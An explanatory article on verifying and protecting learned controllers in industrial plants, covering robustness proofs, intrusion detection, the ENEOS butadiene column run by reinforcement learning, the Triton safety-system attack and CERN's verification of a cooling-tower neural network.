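# Robustness verification and intrusion detection for AI models in safety-critical industrial control

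## Learned controllers, robustness and intrusion detection: the basics

An industrial control system is the set of instruments, computers and networks that keeps a physical process, such as a distillation column or a water-treatment line, close to the conditions its engineers want. For most of their history, these systems ran software that followed rules and equations written by hand. Some plants now leave part of the work to models trained on data, and two fields of research deal with what can go wrong when they do. Robustness verification means trying to show, by proof if possible, that small changes in a model's input cannot make its output dangerous. Intrusion detection means monitoring a plant and its network for signs of tampering. Both fields deal with altered sensor readings, because anyone who can change a reading can change how the model responds.

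### One measurement around the loop

Take a cooled chemical reactor that should stay at 80 °C. A sensor in the vessel measures 81 °C and sends the figure to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its sensors and drives its actuators in a fixed, repeated cycle. The program on the PLC compares the reading with the set point, the value the operators want, and computes a command. An actuator, here the motor on a cooling-water valve, carries the command out. The reactor cools a little, the sensor reports a new temperature, and the cycle starts again. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute, gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. ("Operational technology" is the trade's name for computers that act on the physical world.)

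Large plants run many such loops, and a distributed control system (DCS) connects them. Operators use the DCS to supervise the plant, and it sends set points to the local controllers.

The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from those used for ordinary control. It brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. In the reactor, it might cut off the feed at 95 °C, whatever the PLC is doing. The separation is meant to keep the protection working if ordinary control fails, although NIST notes that some newer designs let the two systems communicate.

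The usual rule inside a PLC is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. If e(t) is the error at time t, here the reading minus the set point, the command is

u(t) = K₁·e(t) + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

The first term responds to the present error. With K₁ = 3, it opens the valve by three percentage points when the temperature is one degree too high. The integral keeps growing while an error persists, which removes small lasting offsets. The derivative responds to the speed of change and damps overshoot. An engineer tunes the three constants. The formula does not model the rest of the plant or predict what will happen in ten minutes.

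At each step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of possible sequences of actions. It picks the sequence that best meets the control objective while keeping every predicted value within its limits. The controller applies only the first action, then solves the problem again with fresh measurements. Engineers have to supply a good model, and the computer has to finish each optimisation before the next step.

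### Where a learned model comes in

The most cautious way to use a learned model is to have it recommend settings that an operator can accept or reject. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies in six other countries, lists this kind of operator support among established and potential uses.

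A model can also estimate a quantity for something else to use. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European particle-physics laboratory, mentions networks that estimate parameters for radiation monitors. It also describes networks that imitate an MPC. Engineers record what the MPC does in many situations and train a network to reproduce it. The network computes its output in a fixed number of arithmetic steps, so it suits a small computer better than an optimiser does. However, the network respects the MPC's constraints only as far as it has learned to, whereas the MPC respects them by construction.

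Finally, a model may set the actuators itself, without MPC. Such controllers often come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a numerical reward, usually in a simulator, where errors do no physical damage. For the reactor, the reward might fall by one point for each degree away from 80 °C and by a further small amount for each litre of cooling water used. The training algorithm tries actions, observes the reward and adjusts the model to favour actions that lead to a high total reward over a long run. Researchers at CERN have used this method to steer particle beams.

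A learned controller is any model, trained on data or in simulation, whose output sets or helps to set an actuator or an operating mode. The term covers some models that advise operators as well as those that control equipment directly. The risks are quite different, because an operator can reject bad advice before it takes effect. CISA and its partners note that when a model acts directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices, and they recommend limiting active control without a person in the loop.

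Many learned controllers are feedforward neural networks, in which numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction only. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a learned vector b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result: h(x) = σ(Wx + b). A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). As long as no unit switches between zero and non-zero, a network of ReLUs is a linear formula, which makes exact proofs about it possible. But each added unit can double the number of combinations of zero and non-zero units, so the proofs can require a very large amount of computation.

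### Small changes in the input

Neural networks can respond to a tiny change of input with a large and wrong change of output. An adversarial example is an input changed within allowed limits so that the model's decision changes. Local robustness is the absence of any such input near a given one. For a network f that sorts inputs into classes, an input x and a largest allowed change ε, it requires that

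for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) gives the same class as f(x)

The bars measure the size of the change, for instance as the largest change in any one sensor reading. When the output is a number such as a valve position, the requirement becomes |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is the largest change in output the engineers will accept. Both requirements are special cases of a general form that Fink and colleagues use, in which every input in a set X must produce an output in a set Y. Here X is a small neighbourhood around x.

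The property covers only inputs near a single input x, and how near depends on the chosen ε. It does not guarantee that the decision at x is correct.

The definition applies whether or not an attacker caused the perturbation. Fink and colleagues list sensor noise, environmental disturbances and inaccurate modelling as other sources of the same perturbations. A thermometer that reads half a degree high gives the controller the same input whether the cause is ageing or sabotage. However, an attacker can aim for the worst point in the neighbourhood, which noise reaches only by chance. Drift pushes the reading in one direction for weeks and may take the error beyond ε, where the robustness result no longer applies.

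Attackers can imitate drift, too. *Sherlock* (Wagner, Bader and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of simulated attacks on power grids, includes an intruder who sits between a substation and the control centre and gradually raises the reported voltage over ten minutes. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), a detector comparison from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, includes a simulated attack consisting of slow sensor drift with occasional dropouts. The model can also become outdated while every sensor works perfectly, because the inputs may no longer resemble the training data if the plant changes its production process. CISA calls this model drift.

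### Tests, attacks and proofs

A toy controller with a single ReLU is enough to show how the methods of checking differ. Let x be the reactor temperature and let the valve opening, in per cent, be

f(x) = 40 + 3·max(0, x − 80)

At a reading of 79.5 °C, the controller sets the valve to 40 per cent. Suppose the sensor may be wrong by up to one degree, and the engineers will allow the valve to move by one percentage point. Ordinary testing tries some of the possible readings, such as 78.5, 79, 79.5 and 80 °C. These all give 40 per cent, so the controller looks steady.

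An attack instead searches for the worst input, often by following the slope of the output. If it starts at 79.5 °C, it finds no slope to follow and fails. If it starts at 80.2 °C, it climbs to 80.5 °C, where the valve opens to 41.5 per cent and breaks the limit. A successful attack proves that the limit can be broken, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under attack, is therefore an upper bound on the model's robustness. If an attack leaves 70 of 100 inputs correctly classified, the robust accuracy is 70 per cent, but a better attack could lower it.

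Formal verification covers a whole set of inputs at once and produces either a mathematical proof or a counterexample. For readings between 78.5 and 80.5 °C, x − 80 lies between −1.5 and 0.5. The ReLU turns that range into 0 to 0.5, so the valve stays between 40 and 41.5 per cent for every reading in the interval, including untested ones. This calculation shows that the one-point limit is false and proves that a two-point limit would hold.

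A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. A safety case needs soundness, but many fast verifiers give up completeness for speed. They push ranges through the network, much as above, and lose track of how the values depend on each other. Suppose two units both compute the same number, between 0 and 0.5, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but arithmetic on the ranges gives anything from −0.5 to 0.5. Such a verifier will sometimes return "unknown" for a property that holds, so that result is not evidence of danger. According to Fink and colleagues, tools that combine several techniques have verified properties of networks with up to tens of thousands of ReLUs. Plain search works on even larger networks, but it can only find failures, not prove that there are none.

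A plant can be unsafe even if the network controlling it is robust. In a running loop, each output changes the next input, so a deviation that is harmless once may build up over a hundred cycles. A proof that the plant is safe therefore has to include the plant's dynamics and bound the reachable set, which is all the states the plant and controller can reach from given starting states in a given time.

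### Watching for intruders

Control equipment itself is hard to secure. NIST says it usually lasts 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, and older devices may lack encryption or even password protection. Updates need thorough testing, and owners must often plan the necessary outages days or weeks ahead. Disconnecting the plant from the internet helps, but Sarad Venugopalan explains in *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* (Communications of the ACM) that this may not be enough, because malware can arrive through contractors who supply parts and software, and insiders have physical access. These problems have led to interest in intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic or process data and raise an alarm at signs of an attack. Owners can add one without replacing the controllers.

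Signature-based intrusion detection compares data with stored patterns of known attacks, so it misses attacks that nobody has catalogued. Anomaly-based detection compares data with a description of normal behaviour, often a learned one, and reports departures from it. This approach suits industrial plants, whose operations are far more repetitive than office work.

Detectors also differ in the data they examine. A network detector examines who sends messages, how often and in what form, while a process-data detector examines the physical values those messages carry. Some process-data detectors compute the residual, the difference between a sensor's reading and the value predicted by a model of the plant, and raise an alarm when it grows too large. Others check physical relationships, or invariants. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), a paper on water infrastructure, gives the example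 of mass balances across storage vessels. If two cubic metres of water an hour flow into a tank and one flows out, the level must rise. A level reading that stays flat suggests a leak, a broken sensor or falsified data. These relationships can't be checked at stages of the plant that have no meters.

Network monitoring and process monitoring each miss some attacks. Wagner and colleagues describe a compromised field device that confirms commands without carrying them out, so the traffic looks normal and the attack is visible only in the physical state. Conversely, a network detector can notice an unknown device when it joins the network, before it affects the process. Detection also depends on which quantity is measured. When a simulated attack in Blakely's study fixed sensors at an abnormal value, detectors that check how high or low a reading is caught it easily. A detector that tracks only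 how fast readings change rated the stuck sensors as more stable than healthy ones.

A persistent problem with anomaly detection is that unusual behavior is not always malicious. Wagner and colleagues ran five published process-data detectors on a small simulated power grid. Two of them raised a continuous alarm for most of the test. The best of the others caught 16 of 18 attacks but also gave 33 false alarms in twelve hours, all set off by harmless events such as switching and maintenance. The researchers had already filtered out the measurements that such events affected most, which a real operator could not do.

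Office security software can cut off a suspicious laptop, and a mistake means an irritated employee and a reboot, but a plant often cannot reboot a controller without stopping production. Lamberts and colleagues (2023) caution in *SoK*, a survey of research on industrial intrusion detection, that blocking suspicious traffic may do more harm than the suspected attack. A person therefore has to investigate each alarm, and CISA warns that false alarms distract operators, lead to further human error and can cause needless downtime or even safety incidents.

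A detector that decides once every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. By Blakely's arithmetic, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent then produces about 29 false alarms a day, and a rate of 0.1 per cent produces about three. Even at three a day, a plant that suffers one attack a year gets more than a thousand false alarms for each real attack. Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be. Some false alarms may be useful because they reveal a fault such as a failing pump, but somebody still has to spend time investigating them.

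Certification is a formal judgement, usually by an independent body, that a piece of equipment and the way its makers developed it meet a published standard. For a safety function, the standard includes a required level of reliability. Fink and colleagues point out that IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, does not yet cover the use of neural networks in these systems.

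## A learned controller in daily production: the ENEOS butadiene column

A model trained by reinforcement learning has controlled two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, since January 2022, except during maintenance shutdowns. The column purifies butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was the elastomers business of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, supplied both the plant's DCS and the learned controller. Almost all public information about the controller's performance comes from these companies.

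### Two valves under manual control

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. Heating turns part of the mixture into vapour, which rises and becomes richer in the substance that boils more easily, while the rest runs down as liquid. In this column the boiling points are close together, so small disturbances matter. The liquid has to stay near a set level because swings can harm product quality. The column is heated partly by waste heat and partly by steam, which costs money, so operators want to use as much waste heat as they can without upsetting the level. A sudden shower of rain or a change in the feed can disturb the balance.

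In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a set of interviews from the plant, staff recall that engineers had tried and failed to automate the two valves using the DCS and advanced process control (APC). APC software predicts how the process will respond and adjusts the set points of PID loops accordingly. Yokogawa (2022), in its announcement of the first field test, gives general reasons for such failures. PID performs poorly when there are several disturbances at once or frequent changes of target, and APC performs poorly with rapid vaporisation or large changes in the raw material. None of the companies' accounts compares the learned controller with a newly designed MPC, so their figures show an improvement on manual operation but not how well the best conventional controller would have done.

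Operators therefore adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). METI, the Japanese industry ministry that subsidised the project, expected automation to save about 70 person-days a year. Assuming eight-hour days, that is roughly one minute for each of the 96 daily rounds. The interruptions may have been a bigger burden than the hours, and the plant could also save steam.

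### Training in a simulator

The learning algorithm is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and operating data, and trained the algorithm in it.

The name describes the method. A policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action, and dynamic policy programming limits how far each round of training can move it. Instead of the plain reward, training maximises the long-run sum of

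r(s, a) − (1/η)·log[π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, π(a|s) is the new policy's probability of choosing that action, and π₀(a|s) is the previous policy's probability of choosing it. The second term is, on average, a penalty for departing from the previous policy, and a smaller η makes the penalty larger. With a small η, a few misleading simulator runs therefore cannot overturn everything the controller has learned. "Kernel" means that the algorithm estimates an action's value from its results in similar situations. "Factorial" means that it makes a separate choice for each valve. For ten valves with five possible positions each, it scores 50 separate options instead of almost ten million combinations. For two valves the reduction is small, from 25 to 10.

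Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on the algorithm, says in the announcement by Yokogawa (2023) that reward design is the key to reinforcement learning. For this column, the reward has to penalize both departures from the target level and steam use. If the penalty for steam is too high, the controller will tolerate larger swings in the level. The announcements do not give the reward formula.

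### From advice to direct control

Before letting the model control the plant, engineers checked it against past operating data to see whether its output was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They then fed it live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. When the engineers found a behaviour hard to explain, or could not see a clear energy benefit, they went back to training the model.

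Old data can support only part of this check. Engineers can use it to see what the model would have recommended at a given moment, but the next recorded reading follows from what the operator did. If the model would have opened a valve that the operator closed, the engineers needed the simulator or the column itself to find out how the column would have responded.

For the next six months, the model only gave advice. It displayed recommended valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The model now had to deal with the real column, but this stage also left some of its behavior untested. Operators are most likely to reject recommendations that look strange to them, and nobody learns what a rejected recommendation would have done.

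During the first 35 days that the model controlled the valves directly, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff now describe these moves as something to learn from, and one points out that a person cannot work both valves at the same time. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of FKDPP, but the phone calls suggest that operators did not always receive the explanations. An anomaly detector that has learned the operators' habits could also mistake the model's unfamiliar moves for an intrusion.

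### Results at Yokkaichi and Fadhili

The first run of direct control lasted from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies report that nobody took over manually during those 840 hours and that the column made no off-specification product. Operators working at their previous rate would have made 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time.

Over the following year, the model kept operating as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C between winter and summer and the feedstock changed daily. Steam use fell by about 40 per cent compared with manual control. According to Yokogawa, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's consumption. The controller keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target, and the staff would like to reach 2 per cent. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in its production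 technology department, told a Yokogawa user conference in 2026 that the system had run for more than four years without model-related problems. Control Global reported his talk in Yokogawa-sponsored coverage.

The companies' accounts differ on whether the same model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement says it did, although engineers had modified the plant during the shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. Yokogawa's interview feature says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the feature is right, the 840 hours and the following year belong to different versions of the model. Operating experience with one version is weaker evidence about another, because retraining can change the response to situations that the older version handled well. Even for a single version, four years is a short record compared with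 the failure rates that safety standards set.

Yokogawa has since applied the algorithm at a larger installation, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reported in 2025 that several FKDPP agents together control an acid-gas removal unit there. Such a unit washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with a chemical called an amine, then heats the amine with steam so it can be reused. Engineers introduced the agents in three phases, after the same sequence of simulator training and evaluation. In initial results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity. The companies published these figures before completing a detailed evaluation.

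Yokogawa also uses the algorithm to save energy in its own semiconductor factory, according to Yokogawa vice president Hiroshi Tanoguchi in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*. Since February 2023 the company has sold a version for small controllers near the equipment, with control cycles as short as a hundredth of a second. The team at Yokkaichi reviewed individual actions for six months, but an operator cannot do that at this speed.

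### The layers around the model

Sakura said at the conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The first barrier is a set of rule-based limits on what the model may do. In their simplest form, such limits cut off any command outside a permitted range:

u = min(u_max, max(u_min, u_model))

If the range is 20 to 60 per cent and the model outputs 75, the valve receives 60. The DCS alarms and interlocks stay active. Interlocks block or force an action when a fixed condition holds, for example by preventing a pump from starting when its inlet valve is closed. The plant also has safety instrumentation, and operators can switch the AI off and return to ordinary DCS operation. The project team planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

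None of the companies' accounts, from the 2022 announcement to Sakura's talk, reports a formal proof about the policy or a search for adversarial examples. Many verification tools are built for ReLU networks, but the published form of FKDPP uses kernels, which are usually smooth curves. For a proof, the engineers would also have to state the property in numbers, such as the largest valve movement they will accept when the level reading changes by one per cent.

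The outside layers work without any such proof because they are designed for a model that may fail. How well they protect the plant depends on what they measure. Suppose the target level is 50 per cent and the sensor sticks at 50 while the liquid rises to 80. The model receives a normal reading, which gives no cause to drain the column. Its commands stay within the permitted range, so the limits have no effect. The DCS alarm uses the same reading and does not sound, and the operator, who could switch the AI off, also sees 50 per cent. Other measurements, such as flow or pressure, may eventually reveal the problem. Otherwise, the remaining protection is a safety instrumented system with its own level sensor.

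A range limit also does not prevent a long series of commands that is harmful even though each one is within the limit, as when a valve stays at a permitted 60 per cent for an hour too long. More elaborate runtime safety envelopes also restrict the model according to the state of the plant.

### The Japanese guidelines

The project could assess such arrangements against a public document, the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. The ministries are METI, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. Tanoguchi says that Yokogawa referred to the guidelines when verifying the ENEOS model. They were hardly an outside test, because Yokogawa's Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the project, and JSR's Masataka Masutani, who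 took it up, had both served on the committee that drafted them. Companies apply the guidelines themselves, and the council states that applying them does not amount to conformity with the IEC 61511 standard.

The council divides quality into three levels:

- Quality in use is what the whole system must achieve for the people who use it.
- External quality is what the learned component must do to make this possible. It covers both avoiding risk and performing well.
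- Internal quality concerns how developers build and maintain the component. Its eight headings include the coverage of the training data, the correctness of the trained model and its stability, which comes closest to robustness.

A team first writes down the quality in use, then derives the external quality from it and decides how strict each requirement has to be. The strictest requirement determines which of three grades of internal quality the developers must meet.

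The guidelines apply this procedure to five uses: predicting the thickness of pipe walls, finding corrosion in images of pipes, diagnosing worn equipment, detecting early signs of abnormality and optimising operation. The Yokkaichi column is an example of the last use.

For risk avoidance, the council uses the levels 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Level 1 corresponds to SIL 1, the lowest of the four safety integrity levels in the functional-safety standards, and the lower numbers subdivide the region below it. The council prohibits giving a learned component any safety function at SIL 2 or above. In simple cases, a team can read the level from a table, which depends on the worst harm from a wrong output and on the part that people play:

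| Worst harm from a wrong output | Output acts directly on the plant | A person confirms each output | Output is only extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of 100 million yen or more | Full SIL assessment | Full SIL assessment | Full SIL assessment |
| Injury that needs treatment, or direct damage of 10 million yen or more | Full SIL assessment | Full SIL assessment | 0.2 |
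| Scratches, or direct damage below 10 million yen | Full SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, if people can easily avoid the harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Where the table calls for a full assessment, the team can also redesign the system, for instance by adding a human check. The level drops by one step, say from 0.2 to 0.1, if the plant has an external safety mechanism, the council's term for conventional software or hardware that constantly monitors and corrects the model's output. Rule-based limits like those at Yokkaichi could qualify, but only if engineers based their design on a SIL assessment.

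The table also connects the learned model to the plant's existing hazard studies. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team examines the plant section by section, asking what would happen if a quantity departed from its design value, for example if flow increased, stopped or reversed, or if pressure rose. If the study finds that the learned system neither starts a dangerous chain of events nor passes one on, the team may use the simple table without a new SIL assessment. It may also consider the study's results when estimating the worst harm. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists this connection among the points that the second edition clarified in March 2021, four months after the first edition.

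The revision also added seven recorded examples. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes one of them, a Yokogawa and JSR project to run a distillation column by reinforcement learning. This is evidently the Yokkaichi project in its advice stage. The component's inputs are the feed rate, temperatures and amounts of product. Its training data came from the simulator and its test data from a year of real operation.

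Under the quality-in-use requirements in the record, the system must not create conditions outside the equipment's safe operating specification. The matching external quality requirement restricts the output range. The output must also be stable under varied conditions, which is expressed in the record as a minimum accuracy for the recommended settings. The performance requirement is that energy efficiency must be higher than before the AI was introduced.

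Stability under varied conditions is close to robustness in the technical sense, but accuracy is a weaker requirement, because a model can be accurate on average over a year of data and still respond badly to a rare combination of readings. Unlike the distillation record, another of the seven records, from a project by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, requires a safeguard that indicates when the plant leaves the range of conditions in the system's training data.

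The summary gives no risk level for the distillation column, but an example with invented figures shows how the procedure would work. Suppose a bad valve setting could cause at most five million yen of damage and a scratch. If the model only supplies extra information, the level is 0.1. If its output counts as a decision that an operator confirms, the level is 0.2. If the model controls the valves directly, the table requires a full SIL assessment, even though the model, the column and the possible damage haven't changed.

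The team can avoid this jump if independent safety systems keep the damage insignificant whatever the model does. The case then moves to the bottom row, and the level is 0 even under direct control. The team must be able to show that those systems are reliable. The amount of evidence the developers have to produce about the model therefore depends largely on the interlocks. This is sensible engineering, since techniques for assessing interlocks are far more mature than those for assessing learned policies. It also makes the argument for the model depend on equipment that the model's developers may not control.

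The Liaison Council's procedure fits Fadhili less well because it assesses each learned component separately, and several agents that control parts of one unit can disturb each other through the process they share. Each agent might pass its own assessment even though together they make the unit oscillate.

### When attackers reach the safety layer

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed malware on its safety controllers. The malware became known as Triton, after the Triconex controllers, which Schneider Electric makes. In June and again in August, some of the controllers detected a fault, went into their safe state and shut down the process. The security company FireEye investigated and reported that December that the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage. In 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed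 charges over the attack against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

The safety controllers' own checks worked in this case, and the plant stopped safely. A more careful intruder might have left the controllers running but unable to respond, and nothing would have looked wrong until the process crossed a limit and the plant didn't shut down. Triton involved no learned controller, but it is directly relevant to plants that have one, because their owners rely on the safety layer to catch the model's mistakes. With that layer disabled, an ordinary model error could become dangerous even if nobody attacked the model.

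Security specialists responded with three main recommendations. The first is to give the safety controllers their own network and keep the computer that programs them off any other network. But operators want to see the state of the safety system on their ordinary screens, and Yokogawa advertises that its DCS can work with safety instrumented systems. A one-way gateway can meet both needs by letting data out of the safety network and blocking commands from coming in.

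The second recommendation is that owners should keep the physical key switch on the front of the safety controller in the running position except during planned work, and store the key elsewhere. In the running position, the controller only runs its existing program, while in the programming position it accepts new ones. Staff at the Saudi plant had left the switch in the programming position. Keeping it in the running position costs almost nothing, and an intruder cannot move the switch over the network, but this gives no protection during the planned work.

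The third is monitoring, where an alarm can report every change in the key's position and a network detector can flag any unexpected message to a safety controller. False alarms should be less of a problem here than in the rest of the plant, because a safety network carries little traffic and engineers rarely reprogram its controllers.

These measures protect the program in the safety controller, but they do not stop someone from falsifying the level reading that the learned model receives, or from replacing the model with an altered version during an update. The Liaison Council expressly leaves cyber security out of its guidelines and tells companies to consider it separately. A company could therefore follow the whole procedure and assign its model level 0 because of the interlocks, without checking whether one intruder could reach both the model and the interlocks. The public accounts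 of the Yokkaichi column mention safety instrumentation and an off switch, but not how the safety network connects to the DCS or who can install a new version of the model.

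## Proving properties of a neural network on a PLC: CERN's cooling towers

The companies behind the Yokkaichi column have published no proof about the model that runs it. Engineers at CERN tried to prove how a small neural network would behave before they let it run a cooling tower. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (2023), Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues described what they believe was the first attempt to verify a neural-network controller in the form of a PLC program. The network, a preliminary version, broke one of its operating rules.

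### The towers and the network

The cooling towers supply cold water to parts of the Large Hadron Collider, such as its cryogenic plants and air-handling units. Hot water enters a tower at the top and air enters at the bottom. In ventilation mode, nozzles spray the water downwards while a fan draws air past it. In showering mode, the fan stays off and the natural draught cools the water. In bypass mode, the water skips the spray. The controller has to keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits and use as little energy as possible, so it must choose the mode and the fan speed together.

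An MPC can make this choice, but it needs more memory and computing power than a PLC usually has, so the researchers trained a network to imitate one. Its inputs are the supply and outlet temperatures of the water and the wet-bulb temperature of the air, which shows how far evaporation can cool the water. After four hidden layers of eight units each, the network produces a fan speed and three scores, one for each mode. A function called softmax turns the scores z₁, z₂ and z₃ into positive numbers that add up to one:

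pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

The PLC selects the mode with the largest pᵢ. Fernández Adiego's *Formal verification of critical PLC programs and neural network controllers at CERN* reports that the team developed the network in Python and translated it automatically into a programming language for Siemens PLCs. The result is an ordinary PLC program, mostly loops that multiply and add.

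### Six properties

The researchers wrote down six things to check:

- Mode reachability: for each of the three modes, some combination of temperatures selects it.
- Fan-speed reachability: some combination of temperatures gives a speed in each of the ranges 0–20, 20–60, 60–80 and 80–100 per cent.
- Fan-speed rule: in ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60 to 100 per cent.
- Monotonicity: if the mode is ventilation and all three temperatures rise, the mode stays the same.
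- Softmax overflow: no softmax output is ever negative, which would be a sign that a number had grown too large for its format.
- Robustness: a slight change in the temperatures does not change the mode.

Verifiers work on claims about every input in a set, so engineers have to ask about reachability by stating the opposite. To find out whether the network ever selects ventilation, they give the tool the claim that it never does:

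for every x in X, mode(x) ≠ ventilation

If the property to be proved is that the network never selects ventilation, a counterexample is welcome because it is a set of temperatures for which the network does select it. A proof would mean that the controller can never use that mode. A counterexample is less welcome if the property is that the fan speed never falls between 20 and 60 per cent, because the fan should be either off or running at 60 per cent or more.

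The robustness check was bound to produce counterexamples. Any controller that uses more than one mode has to switch somewhere, and two inputs on opposite sides of the border between modes can be arbitrarily close. The researchers wanted these counterexamples because they show engineers where the borders lie. A robustness property can hold only for a particular input at some distance from a border.

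The overflow check searches for negative outputs, so it would miss an output that is "not a number" (NaN). In standard floating-point arithmetic, an exponential that grows too large becomes infinity, and infinity divided by infinity gives NaN, for which the test "less than zero" is false.

Translating a property from English into code can also introduce mistakes. In the paper's listing, the fan-speed rule treats ventilation as mode 0, while the monotonicity check treats it as mode 2. Fan speed runs up to 100 in one line and up to 1 in another, and the fan-speed rule lacks the "not" that the other assertions have. These may be errors only in the printed listing. But a verifier would accept such lines without reporting an error, and would check a different property from the one described in English.

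### Bounding a small network

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how the verification methods work. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. (The formula gives the size of x without its sign, so the true maximum is 1.)

Interval arithmetic, which propagates ranges of values through the network, bounds each ReLU's output between 0 and 1 and their sum between 0 and 2. Because 2 is more than 1.5, the verifier must return "unknown", even though no value of x makes both units equal 1.

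Linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between straight lines. If the input z of a unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the line that joins its two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the claim. The lines take little more computation than the intervals, but they keep the link between the two units, which both depend on the same x.

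Splitting on the sign of x also works. If x is positive or zero, the second unit is off and y = x. If x is negative, the first unit is off and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, and this answer is exact because each case is linear.

Relaxation alone is not always enough. Take the same x and the function

w = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at x = 0.5, and suppose the engineers need a proof that w ≤ 0.6. Because w subtracts the second unit, the verifier needs a line below that unit. It can use ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ α·(x − 0.5) for any slope α between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the upper bound on w is 1. With α = 1/4 it falls to 0.75, and no other slope does better. The verifier now splits on the sign of x. For negative x, both units are off and w = 0. For the rest, the first unit is exactly x, and α = 1/2 gives w ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. This completes the proof without a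 split on the second unit.

The α in α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier, refers to adjustable slopes of this kind, which the verifier tunes automatically for every unit. The β refers to a technique for including each split's conditions when computing the bounds.

### Exact encodings

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver handles formulas that mix logic with arithmetic. For the first toy network, the engineer calls the outputs of the two units a and b and writes

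(x ≥ 0 and a = x) or (x < 0 and a = 0)

with a matching line for b. The engineer then adds the range of x and the opposite of the claim, a + b > 1.5. The solver picks one option from each "or" and checks whether the remaining linear conditions can all hold. Here all four combinations lead to a contradiction, so no violating input exists and the claim is true. Many solvers also record why a combination failed, so that they can skip others that would fail for the same reason.

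A mixed-integer program expresses the same choice with a variable δ that must be either 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ x,  a ≤ δ,  a ≤ x + 1 − δ

Under these conditions, a must equal x if δ = 1 and 0 if δ = 0. The optimiser treats b the same way and looks for the largest possible a + b, which is 1. If δ could take any value between 0 and 1, the highest possible a would be (x + 1)/2, which is the line from the relaxation. An optimiser can therefore solve this easier problem first and fix the δ variables to 0 or 1 only where necessary. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no δ, so computing good bounds beforehand can reduce the number of δ variables.

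Branch and bound combines quickly computed bounds with exact splitting. The verifier first bounds the whole problem. If the bound is too loose to prove the claim, it splits on one unit or cuts the input range in two, then bounds each part separately. It drops the parts where it has proved the claim and keeps splitting the others until none is left or it finds a counterexample.

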